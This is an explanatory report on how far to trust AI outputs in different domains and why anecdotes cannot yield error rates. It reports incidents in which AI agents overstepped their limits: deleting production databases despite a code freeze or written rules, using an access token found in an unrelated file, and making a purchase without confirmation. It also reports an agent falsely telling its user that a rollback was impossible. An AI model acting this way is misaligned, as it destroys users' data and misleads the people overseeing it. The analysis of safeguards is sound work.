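# How far to trust AI outputs in different domains, and what to make of conflicting reports about AI reliability

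## What it means to trust an AI output

Trusting an AI output means expecting an AI system's answer or action to serve the purpose at hand. People now use AI for legal briefs, computer programs, medical questions and dinner plans, and they disagree about how well it works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most common concern in a global study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. The right level of trust depends on the task and on what would keep a wrong output from causing harm.

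### How a language model answers

Most of these systems are language models, programs that have been trained on a very large amount of text. Given a passage, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true. Training makes true statements more likely, and many products add search results to the passage the model works from, but the same process also produces false statements that read just as fluently, usually called hallucinations.

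A language model picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical but in practice does not. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He gave an openly available large language model (LLM) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

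He traced the difference to how busy the server was. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change that order. When He switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Queens is in New York City, so both versions were true, but this kind of variation can also cause errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tiny rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. Two people who type the same words may therefore get different answers, one right and one wrong, and both may report truthfully what they saw.

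An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Some of its output consists of commands, such as opening a file, running a program or placing an order. Other software carries them out and returns the results to the model as text, and this repeats until the task is done. Unless the system asks for approval first, a wrong command takes effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (the live data of a running service) despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

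### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of trust in machines, predates the AI systems discussed here. It reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar equipment, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and could come to harm. "Agent" here covers people as well as machines. Earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, or for the risky situation itself. Lee and See separated these meanings with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, such as pasting an AI-written paragraph into a legal brief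 or leaving the autopilot on. Either can exist without the other. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because starting it takes more effort than it saves, and a tired employee may use a tool that he does not much trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it distrust, which leads to disuse. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the equipment's potential benefits.

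Functional specificity, another of their terms, matters at least as much for language models. It is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a machine rather than the machine as a whole. An autopilot has a limited set of modes, but a chatbot will attempt almost anything, so calling it "good" or "unreliable" lumps together tasks that have little in common. A user with high specificity might accept a chatbot's spelling corrections without checking them but look up every statute it mentions.

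People often don't distinguish trust from reliance in ordinary speech, and the same confusion appears in their survey answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% for when the information has to be correct. This is a sensible habit but an odd statement about trust, because an answer doesn't become less likely to be right when more depends on it. Higher stakes change how much assurance a person should want before acting on the answer, which is a matter of reliance.

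Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, and reliability is how dependably it does it. Rabanser and colleagues, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, count a system as reliable if it behaves the same way on repeated runs, holds up under small changes in wording or conditions, fails predictably, and does limited damage when it fails. Improving a system's capability does not automatically improve these properties. A program that solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten is capable of solving it but unreliable at it. A striking demonstration is evidence only of capability, but anyone deciding whether to use the next output needs to know how reliable the system is.

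### What makes a domain

In this report, a domain is a class of tasks that have the same error rate (the share of all outputs that are wrong), are checked in the same way and do similar harm when the output is wrong. Law as a whole is far too broad to be one domain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of tasks that might be delegated to an AI system, including how critical the task is, how uncertain its outcome is, how hard the result is to verify and whether its effects can be reversed. Five features matter most for trust: the error rate, how easily a person notices an error, how much effort checking takes, how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it.

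These features interact, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a simple model of how. Let *A* be the probability that the AI gets a task right and *H* the probability that a person working alone does. The person checks the AI's output, catches a share *D* of its errors, and redoes the task by hand whenever a check turns one up. The chance of a right result is then

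*A* + (1 − *A*) × *D* × *H*

In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the person 75%, so handing the task over without checking is worse than doing it oneself. If the person catches about 38% of the AI's errors, using the AI works as often as doing the task alone, and if the person catches all of them, the success rate rises to 91%. A system that errs more often than its user can therefore still be worth using if the user is good at spotting its mistakes.

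Whether the check is worth its trouble is a separate calculation. In the same model it pays when

(1 − *A*) × *D* × (*H* × *S* − *R*) > *V*

where *S* is the difference in value between success and failure, *R* the cost of redoing the task and *V* the cost of the check. Checking earns its keep when errors are common, the checker can see them and a lot is at stake. One consequence is that people who differ only slightly in their ability to catch errors can have good reason to behave quite differently, one doing the work by hand and the other delegating all of it, because the best choice in the model flips abruptly at a threshold. The basic version leaves things out. Its checker never rejects a correct answer by mistake, and whether an error is reversible enters only through the size of the loss.

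It also matters who bears the consequences of an error. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the employer separate stakes, so delegation can benefit one and hurt the other. A lawyer and his client had similarly separate stakes in a New Mexico murder case. The defence lawyer gave ChatGPT the trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and filed a brief with testimony from witnesses who did not exist. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026), the state's supreme court fined him $5,000, while the client whose appeal rested on the brief was serving a life sentence.

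Two tasks that look the same can differ in whether they can be undone. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, included one task in which the agent searched a folder for a tuition deadline and another in which it wrote and sent an email to a professor. The search changes nothing, but the email can't be recalled. Tomašev and colleagues make the same distinction between drafting an email and sending it. Drafting and sending belong to different domains even when the text is identical and equally likely to contain a mistake.

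### Three tasks compared

| | Case-law citation | Function with tests | Restaurant suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Differs between tools and over time | Rises with the difficulty of the function | Exists only for the factual part |
| How an error shows | It looks like a real citation | A test fails | The place is shut, or the meal disappoints |
| Cost of a check | A database search, plus time to read the opinion | Seconds, once the tests exist | A phone call |
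| Cost of an error | Penalties, harm to the client | Small before release | A poor evening |
| Can one undo it? | With difficulty, after filing | Yes, by restoring the old version | No, but it seldom matters |

An AI-generated legal citation raises two separate questions, whether the case exists and whether it supports the argument. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer filed a brief, drafted with AI, that cited four cases that do not exist. The other side pointed this out about two weeks later, and the court could not find the cases with standard research tools. The lawyer could have run the same search before filing. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) records a $7,500 penalty and, after further misconduct in other matters, an indefinite suspension. The brief also attributed invented quotations to real opinions and misrepresented the legal significance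 of seven other cases. Searching for the case names would have caught none of these errors. Checking whether a case supports the argument takes a reader who knows the law.

Courts also don't always respond to a fictitious case with the same severity. When the Crown Prosecution Service put one before the High Court in England, the judges called it unsatisfactory but decided that it had not affected the outcome, as Rose reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026). A lawyer cannot know beforehand how a court will respond to an invented case, so it makes sense to plan for a severe response.

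The best-known count of court cases involving hallucinated material is kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, who has collected 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New entries fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, a decline that Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered. He may well be right, but the count doesn't show how often AI systems invent cases, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same months.

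The function is the easiest of the three to handle. Suppose a programmer wants code that counts the days between two dates and already has twenty pairs of dates with known answers. Running the code on all twenty takes seconds and exposes any wrong result on those pairs. A high error rate is then tolerable, because the programmer can just try again after a failure. The programmer now relies mostly on the tests instead of the model, and should trust the code only as far as the tests cover it. If no pair spans a leap day, a mistake about leap days will go unnoticed. Tests also don't limit what else an agent might access or change while it works, so many programmers confine agents to a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment with access only to permitted files and network addresses.

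Part of the chatbot's answer about the restaurant, such as whether the place is charming, is a matter of preference and can't be wrong in the way a fact can. Tomašev and colleagues treat this subjectivity as a separate characteristic of a task. The address and opening hours can be wrong, but a mistake would matter so little that most people reasonably don't check them. If the diner has a severe nut allergy and asks which dish is safe, a mistake could cause serious harm, so skipping the check is no longer reasonable, even though the chatbot and the conversation are the same.

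### Two questions

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of those who used language models said they had personally come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. These reports can differ even if nobody is lying or careless, because people bring different tasks, get different answers, and check them to different degrees. The percentages therefore measure how many people noticed errors, not how many errors the models made. One question is what an outsider should conclude when honest people report opposite experiences with the same system. A more practical question is how trust should vary with the domain and with safeguards, meaning anything outside the model that catches its errors or limits their damage. The evidence on both comes from individual reports, repeated tests, expert audits, experiments with users, surveys and records of actual use.

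## Individual reports of success and failure

In June 2025 a technology blogger complained to a friend who works on Gemini, Google's AI system, that the AI summaries above Google's search results were wrong every time he saw one. The friend constantly used the summaries to look up technical terms and hardware specifications, and found them helpful. When the blogger sent screenshots of recent mistakes, the friend replied, "We are seeing the opposite."

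### The newspaper clipping

At the friend's prompting, the blogger asked Gemini to transcribe an old newspaper article about Halloween at an English infants' school, a task with one right answer. Gemini's sentences were fluent but departed from the text. It wrote that the children were "engaged in trying out all sorts of imaginations", where the text recognition on a reader's iPhone gave "enjoying stretching their imaginations". The blogger found half a dozen mistakes in about 300 words, and thought that correcting them had probably taken longer than Gemini had saved. ChatGPT also invented sentences. Tesseract, an older text-recognition program, did far better. He wrote that it might mistake a speck of dust for a comma but had never made up a sentence.

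Some of his readers got different results. One put the clipping through Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and reported that each transcribed it perfectly on the first try. This surprised the reader, who had often seen Gemini hallucinate. Another gave Gemini the two excerpts shown in the post and reported that it transcribed both without errors.

The blogger and his readers may not have used the same image. The blogger recalled that the full scan was about 2,400 pixels wide for six columns of text, or some 400 pixels a column, whereas at least two readers used the short excerpts. Some services also shrink a large picture before the model receives it. A reader who had spent a year testing such models had once submitted a very long image. The service shrank it until the text was illegible, and the model made up the whole transcription. If something similar happened to the clipping, the blogger and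 his readers were giving the models different tasks.

They may also have used different models. "Gemini" and "ChatGPT" are products that have each offered several models, and users can't always tell which one they are using. A reader asked the blogger for the image size and the exact model, but he gave only the image size. The version can matter a great deal: the same reader had got garbage from a 6-gigabyte version of one openly available model, while someone else got much better results from a 9-gigabyte version running in different software. The prompts probably differed too, and chance alone can change the output from one run to the next. Nobody reported running the same image through the same model several times, which would have shown how much chance contributed.

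The blogger checked the output against the original, but the readers who wrote "perfectly" or "100% accurate" didn't describe how they had checked theirs. Someone skimming could easily miss an error like "engaged in trying out all sorts of imaginations". The blogger suspected that differences in checking explain much of the wider disagreement about AI, since it seemed less competent to him the more he knew about a subject. They may explain some of it, but there's no reason to assume that the readers were careless. Most likely, Gemini invented text for him and transcribed correctly for them. Both results come from mid-2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would transcribe today.

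### Three deletions by coding agents

The clipping wasted a little of its owner's time. An AI agent can do far more damage, and reports of that damage usually come from people who have to explain a loss.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Rabanser and colleagues cite this deletion. The agent could delete the data because Replit used a single database for development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr writes that Replit's platform had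 no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr recovered its data. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function, including rollback of database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation.

Lemkin blamed the tool. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, largely agreed, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and offering a refund, and Replit began to separate development databases from live ones. SaaStr did ask "Our fault?" in its account, but answered that nobody there had imagined that the two were the same database. The Stack was less sympathetic, noting that Lemkin seemed to have believed the agent about the rollback when the guide said otherwise. These positions are compatible, since Replit built a product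 that allowed the accident and Lemkin relied on the agent's statement about recovery when he could have checked it.

NDTV (2025) mistakenly reported that the tool had deleted a firm's "entire code base", meaning its programs. SaaStr lost data from a live database, as Fortune (2025) reported. Several accounts also repeat the agent's own claim that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty. A language model produces an account of its motives the same way it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback, so its claim is very weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

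In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a service for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, which deleted the storage volume holding the database in nine seconds.

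Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nothing warned him it could also delete storage. Railway's interface for programs didn't require confirmation. The backups he knew of were in the same volume and were deleted with it, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He had also given the agent written rules. In its "confession" the agent quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that stores the history of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting a storage volume, and it didn't prevent the deletion.

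Railway's version, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts Crane on two points. Crane had written that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project and says that Crane's had the broadest scope available, though he concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. None of the tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so part of Crane's complaint stands. The second point is the backups. The deletion had only made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps copies at another site for disasters, and it recovered all the data.

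Railway conceded a third point. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but programs that sent the same command did not. Railway's staff knew of the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that deletion by a program was immediate and permanent. The thread was about a volume that another customer had lost eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made by programs.

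Crane blamed Cursor and, more harshly, Railway. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Railway employee blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. Many people online blamed Crane himself, and Baba Aissa (2026) used one such verdict ("it's entirely this guy's fault") as the headline of *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). All the accounts agree on the mechanism, though. A narrower token or a confirmation that the agent could not supply would probably have prevented the loss, and a delay before deletion would have made it easy to reverse. The disagreement about the cause is mostly about who should have provided these safeguards.

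Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. A week later, Chandler still wrote that PocketOS was restoring its database from the three-month-old backup, even though the same article quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. Crane's first account was accurate about the backup when he wrote it. A first-hand report is the best place to start, but it's worth checking for a later one by the same person.

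The last of the three deletions has the weakest evidence, because the developer's original Reddit post is gone, as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* noted in September 2026. SecurityLab's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) gives the fullest surviving description. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a mirror copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Only after the script had run for 103 seconds did the agent tell the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

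The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project, so the headline figure depends on the developer's own sorting. The agent could run a script it had written on the only current copy of the work. Claude Code has a sandbox, but SecurityLab notes that it doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux component. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, which was other Reddit users' main criticism, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

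SecurityLab points out that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. TechRadar wrote "allegedly" in its headline, but SC Media UK, working from TechRadar's article, presented the deletion as fact. The described mechanism is plausible, since following a link into the wrong folder is an ordinary programming mistake. Still, this case deserves less confidence than the other two, in which the companies involved confirmed the deletion.

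A report can also describe real damage but blame the wrong cause. In March 2026 a Claude Code user found that something was wiping unsaved changes from a project every ten minutes. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, blamed Claude Code on evidence that seemed strong, including more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a check that found no other program touching the files. The log entries were genuine, but the user later traced the problem to a bug in a tool they had built and left running on the same machine. Anyone who had read only the first version would have counted it as an AI failure.

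### A success that outsiders could check

Reports of success raise the same doubts, but a few include a way to resolve them. One such report concerns ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. The US standards body NIST adopted it in 2000 together with a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects the signatures depend on. Each curve came from a "seed", a long number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to hide a weakness.

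The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a joke, such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", into a number of fixed length. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda repeated it as a rumour when he offered a reward for the solution in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. No one could find the sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained that there was none, because the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

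Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure, which feeds the time in seconds to the generator and takes its output one byte at a time. Every run of 20 bytes is a candidate seed. If it gives a curve that fails the requirements, the procedure moves on to the next 20 bytes. Valsorda verified the claim by writing his own program to do this, so he didn't have to trust Anthropic or Claude. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte seeds and only some 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so a generator started from one of those seconds would practically never produce a published seed by accident.

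Despite the match, about twice as many seeds pass the known requirements as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. He credits ten named people at Anthropic with solving the riddle, while the company's title credits Claude. Rerunning the algorithm can't show how the people and Claude divided the work, or how many other old puzzles Claude has attempted without success. The answer itself is still about as certain as such things get. The joke sentence, by contrast, misled people for years and apparently came from an insider's memory, which Valsorda suggests was faulty.

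### Collections of reports

A collection of reports can also be hard to interpret. Damien Charlotin's database of court cases with hallucinated material is the most careful such effort in law, but it leaves out errors that nobody caught and the number of errors per filing. The Cleveland brief, with its many errors, would add one case to the total, the same as a brief with a single wrong citation. Tests that put questions to legal research tools and have experts grade the answers avoid both problems, because the testers know how many answers they collected.

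Other collections cover harm from AI of every kind. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, groups press reports of the same event under a single incident. Ten articles about PocketOS would therefore count as one incident, but an event that no journalist or user writes about doesn't enter the archive. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also runs an incident monitor, and software writes some of its text. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the label "AI generated" on its summary and on its reasons for classing the event as an incident. It records "significant data loss", although the loss lasted only a weekend. A reader who counts incidents there would count this one the same as a permanent loss.

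The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Chandler cites the figure as evidence that such behaviour is increasing. Whether about four cases a day is a lot depends on how many million tasks people gave to agents in those months. The count would also rise if more people used agents, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

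Some collections are also one-sided by design. Crane's post lists earlier failures of Cursor, including an agent that kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and one that deleted a user's dissertation. "The pattern is clear," he concludes. The list makes it hard to treat his own loss as an isolated event. But he compiled it while his customers were rebuilding their bookings by hand, and he had no reason to include sessions in which Cursor followed instructions.

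Collections of individual reports are most useful for showing how things go wrong. A reader of a dozen accounts of deleted databases will learn to ask where the backups are and what each access token permits. After a Claude Code agent deleted his course platform's database, Alexey Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Chandler reports that he added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, without changing anything about the agent.

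### What a usable report contains

To be usable, a report must include six facts that would let a stranger repeat the attempt, or at least judge whether it resembles their own work.

| Fact | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Whether two people used the same system. "Gemini" is not enough; Crane's "Claude Opus 4.6", running in Cursor, is. |
| Settings | What the model received and could do: image size, search, tools, whether the agent needed approval for commands |
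| Task | Whether the inputs match. The exact prompt and file are better than a description. |
| Number of attempts | Whether the result is typical or the best or worst of twenty |
| How the reporter checked | Whether "perfect" means compared word by word or merely glanced at |
| Safeguards in place | Whether the loss required one failure or several |

The model version can be hard to identify because the software may change the model during the work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety software had automatically moved the developer to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed to it. A developer who noted the model only at the start would have named the wrong one. The version should therefore come from the session's log where there is one.

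People most often omit the number of attempts, which changes the meaning of a result more than anything else in the table. "It solved the problem" can describe a system that succeeds every time or one that succeeded on the ninth attempt, after which the user stopped and reported the success. For failures, the description of safeguards matters about as much. SaaStr's fuller account shows that the code freeze was only a request and that nothing blocked the agent from ignoring it, whereas "The agent ignored a code freeze" suggests that the agent broke through a barrier.

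A single report that includes all six facts establishes that something can happen under the stated conditions. Valsorda's check shows that work with Claude can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for years. Crane's account, together with Railway's, shows that an agent with written rules against destructive commands can delete a live database without being asked to. Neither example shows how often such things happen. After these incidents, Replit separated its databases and Railway added a delay to deletions. Neither company needed an error rate to see that it should, because the change was small compared with what a customer could lose. But someone deciding whether to read every line of an agent's code, or how many of a chatbot's citations to look up, does need the rate.

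## Why anecdotes cannot be added up into an error rate

An AI system doesn't necessarily fail half the time just because 500 of 1,000 posts about it describe a failure. The posts come from a much larger number of uses, the denominator, and people don't choose at random which uses to write about. Knowing the denominator would help less than one might expect, because the uses people write about would still differ from the ones they don't.

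### From uses to stories

Suppose a system fails in a share *e* of its uses, and people are *k* times as likely to tell others about a failure as about a success. If they tell a success with probability *q*, they tell a failure with probability *kq*. Stories of failure then make up *ekq* of all uses, and stories of success make up (1 − *e*)*q*. When we divide the failures by the total, *q* cancels:

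share of failures among stories = *ek* / (*ek* + 1 − *e*)

This equals *e* only if *k* is 1 (or if the system always fails or never does). In terms of odds, the ratio of failures to successes among the stories is *k* times the ratio in actual use, so almost any mix of stories fits almost any error rate, given a suitable *k*. Here are three systems, each with 100,000 uses:

| Error rate | *k* | Failures that people tell | Successes that people tell |
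|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 98 of 2,000 | 98 of 98,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 80 of 20,000 | 80 of 80,000 |
| 60% | 2/3 | 60 of 60,000 | 60 of 40,000 |

The stories about each of these systems would be half failures and half successes. The system with the 2% error rate might be a coding agent whose rare mistakes do enough damage that people write about them. The one with the 60% error rate might be a model that people try on open mathematical problems, where successes are more newsworthy than failures.

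*k* also depends on how serious a failure is, who reports it and where, so it isn't a fixed property of a system. Jer Crane wrote about PocketOS because an agent had deleted his database, but people rarely post about agents that leave their databases intact. On a vendor's page of customer successes, *k* is close to zero. Selective sharing multiplies *k*. If users are five times as likely to post a failure as a success, and readers are four times as likely to pass on a failure as a success, then *k* is 20 among the stories that are passed on. In those stories, a system with a 2% error rate would appear to fail 29% of the time.

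### Errors that nobody notices, and different work

Users often don't know which of their uses failed, though the formula assumes they do. If a system has an error rate of 30%, a user who notices a tenth of the errors would see a 3% error rate, and one who notices nine tenths would see 27%. Even if both honestly described every use, their rates would differ by a factor of nine. Errors are hard to spot in an unfamiliar subject, as the blogger with the newspaper clipping suspected, so the user who notices fewer isn't necessarily careless.

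Errors that users miss enter the collection as successes. If users notice a fraction *d* of errors, the formula still works with *ed* in place of *e*. For the same system with *k* = 4, failures would make up 11% of the stories from people who notice a tenth of the errors and 60% of the stories from people who notice nine tenths.

People also use the same system for different work. Suppose it errs on 3% of requests for code that comes with tests and on 30% of requests for obscure citations. A programmer whose requests are 90% code and 10% citations gets errors 5.7% of the time. A lawyer with the opposite mix gets them 27.3% of the time. Each figure is an average over one person's work, so neither is the system's overall error rate, and neither applies to someone with a different mix. The two users might agree if they compared their error rates for code and citations separately.

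Agreement between users can be just as misleading. Suppose the programmer notices every error, while the lawyer notices every failed test but only one in five bad citations. The lawyer then sees an error rate of 5.7% (0.3% from code and 5.4% from citations), the same as the programmer's. They would agree about how good the system is, although the lawyer has received nearly five times as many errors and may have included most of them in court filings.

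Chance also makes people's experiences differ. If people each use a system 20 times and its error rate is 10%, about 12% of them will see no errors and about 13% will see four or more, even if they all do the same work and notice every error.

### Why a larger collection does not help

Luck evens out as the number of stories grows, but the effect of *k* does not. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for how far the average of any sample lies from the average of the population it came from. Applied to stories about AI, it reads

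share of failures among stories − true error rate = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of all uses that become stories. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much outcomes vary, and it equals √(*e*(1 − *e*)) when each use either fails or succeeds. The term *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across all uses between failing and becoming a story.

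The formula holds however people choose which uses to tell stories about. For each use, *R* is 1 if it becomes a story and 0 if not, and *X* is 1 if it fails and 0 if not. The share of failures among the stories is the average of *R* × *X* divided by the average of *R*, and the average of *R* is *f*. Subtracting the average of *X* from that share leaves the covariance of *R* and *X* divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that standard deviation by *f* gives the square root in the formula.

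Suppose an AI is used a million times, with a true error rate of 10%. People report one failure in 40 and one success in 120, so *k* is 3. That makes 2,500 stories of failure and 7,500 of success, which together cover 1% of all uses. The correlation between failing and being reported is about 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible. With *f* at 1%, the square root is 9.95, and *σ* is 0.3. Multiplying these two by the correlation gives 0.15, or 15 percentage points, so a true rate of 10% looks like 25%. The reporting formula also gives 25%, from 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9).

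A random sample can also miss the truth, by an amount that depends on its size. For an error rate of 10%, a random sample of four uses typically misses by 15 percentage points, so the 10,000 stories are about as informative about the error rate as four uses picked at random. Meng's general bound for a correlation of 0.05 is 400 × *f*/(1 − *f*), which is also about four when *f* is 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of stories. With 100 million uses there would be a million stories, but 25% would still be failures and they would still be only as informative as about four random cases. The margin of error in the usual textbook calculation, however, would shrink from about 0.9 points to 0.09 around the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

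Persuading more people to report their experiences doesn't necessarily help either. If people reported every failure and a third of the successes, the reports would cover 40% of all uses. Failures would still make up 25% of the reports, though only 10% of uses failed, because a failure would still be three times as likely to be reported as a success (*k* = 3). Making failures and successes equally likely to enter the record does help. An office log that captured 86% of the failures and 79% of the successes would give a failure rate within one point of the true one.

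Researchers could measure how far unrepresentative samples skewed vaccination surveys because they had an official count for comparison. In spring 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that by May the survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. In April, a week of its responses estimated that share no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses in each round but recruited its panel more carefully, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 rounds out of 11. The Facebook survey at least invited a random selection of users each day, whereas people who post about AI decide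 for themselves to do so.

Two of the researchers behind the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani, objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but replied that they had designed it to follow trends and compare places. A constant bias cancels when one subtracts last week's figure from this week's. By early May the survey's ranking of the states agreed well with the official one. Even in late March, when its ranking was close to its worst, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. This is a fair objection to calling the survey worthless, but it only partly defends the trends. As Bradley and colleagues point out, the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

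Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that the formula treats every recorded answer as true, a condition that Meng also states. People who say they have had a vaccine usually have, but a user may say that a chatbot's answer was right because they missed the error. In the example with a true rate of 10% and *k* = 3, suppose that users notice only 36% of the errors. Failures would then make up about 10% of the stories. This matches the true rate only because the two distortions cancel, which nobody could learn from the stories.

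This bias is hard to correct for mainly because, as Meng notes, the data defect correlation can't be calculated from the sample itself, which contains only the cases that made it in. Pollsters can estimate it once the votes are counted. For a large survey before the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters, a tenth of the size in the example above. Even that was enough to make the answers of 2.3 million people no more informative than about 400 answers from a random sample. For most uses of AI, nobody ever publishes a true count of errors to check against.

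### Stories as filtered evidence

A story can still be evidence, but its weight depends on how it came to be told. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Before any flips, the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

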